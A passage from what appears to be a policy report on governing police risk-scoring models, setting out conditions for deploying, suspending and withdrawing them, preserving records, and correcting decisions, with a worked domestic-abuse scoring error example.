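A force does not have to wait for a new law before it decides what would make it switch off a model. The chief constable should sign the conditions before officers see the first score, because people who have spent years on a model will be tempted to excuse its failures. The time limits below are only examples:

| Decision | Conditions |
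|---|---|
| Deploy | The model beats officers and a simple count on recent local cases; staff can reproduce any score; the impact and equality assessments are complete; a named person owns the model |
| Restrict | The model works for some groups or purposes only, such as adults but not children |
| Suspend | A data feed fails; an alarm stays unexplained for 14 days; the gap in errors between groups passes the agreed limit; the model loses its owner |
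| Withdraw | Staff cannot fix the fault within three months; the model fails a second test against a simpler method; nobody can reproduce its scores; its purpose or legal basis has gone |

Suspending a model should be easier than reinstating it. The model's owner, the data protection officer and the chair of the ethics committee should each be able to order a suspension, but only the chief constable should be able to lift it, after seeing new test results. The Dutch probation service kept using its faulty tool for about seven months after inspectors warned it. Under such a rule, the service would have had to stop using the tool first and plan the new arrangements during the suspension.

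Before it withdraws a model, the force must decide what staff will do without it. If the model ranks victims of domestic abuse by risk, switching it off with no replacement could leave some of them unprotected. Officers could go back to using their own risk grades and a count of recent incidents. Victims who already have protection because of a score should keep it until an officer has reviewed their case.

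Permission to use a model should also expire after a year unless someone renews it. Chicago's scores went without an update for almost two and a half years while officers could still see them. An expiry date would have forced the department to notice the lapse.

On the published evidence, Avon and Somerset's Offender Management App does not meet the conditions for deployment. The force has released figures for precision and recall, but no error rates by ethnicity and no comparison with officers or a simple count. Restricting the model's use would be a reasonable first step, because these gaps do not prove that it is harmful. Officers could use a high score as a reason to read someone's file but not to visit them, and they should not treat a low score as reassurance. The force is looking for an independent reviewer, and it should suspend the model if that reviewer cannot fill the gaps by a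 fixed date.

### Preserving records and correcting decisions

When a force withdraws a model, it should take these steps in order:

1. Save a locked copy of the model, its code, variables, thresholds, past scores and access logs.
2. Remove the scores from every app, including those that councils and schools use.
3. Publish the reason for the withdrawal, the dates of use and the number of people scored.
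4. Find the people whose treatment may have changed because of a score.
5. Review those decisions and correct them.

Bristol's exploitation models ended without a record of the reason, and nobody can now carry out the fourth step properly.

Keeping old scores conflicts with the duty not to hold personal data longer than necessary, and with the wishes of people like Pegram who want their data deleted. The force can limit the conflict by letting only auditors open the locked copy and setting a date to destroy it. If someone asks for deletion earlier, the force should first offer them a copy, since it may be their only evidence for a claim.

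According to the ICO's guidance, police no longer have to record why staff looked at personal data. If forces stop recording this, their access logs will become less informative. A log may show that an officer opened a score on 3 May, for example, but not that the officer was choosing whom to visit. Forces should keep recording the reason for access when a model affects individuals.

Suppose a domestic abuse model has treated blank answers as "no" for six months. In that time it scored 12,000 victims and flagged the top 600. The force corrects the error, runs the model again on the data from each original scoring date, and again flags the top 600. The two lists share 450 names, so the faulty version missed 150 people whom the correct one would have flagged, and flagged 150 others instead.

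Officers should first contact the 150 missed victims safely, because some may still be in danger, and reassess their risk now without relying on scores that are months old. Access logs show that officers opened 60 of the other 150 scores, and case notes show that they acted differently in 25 of those cases. The force should review all 25. It should also check a sample of the remaining 125, because an officer may have heard about a score in a meeting without opening it.

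The force must then send corrections to every agency that received inaccurate data. It should tell the people affected what happened, unless doing so would put someone at risk, and explain how to complain or claim compensation. If a score helped keep someone out of a scheme such as Durham's Checkpoint, that person needs both a corrected score and a new decision from an officer who has not seen the old score.
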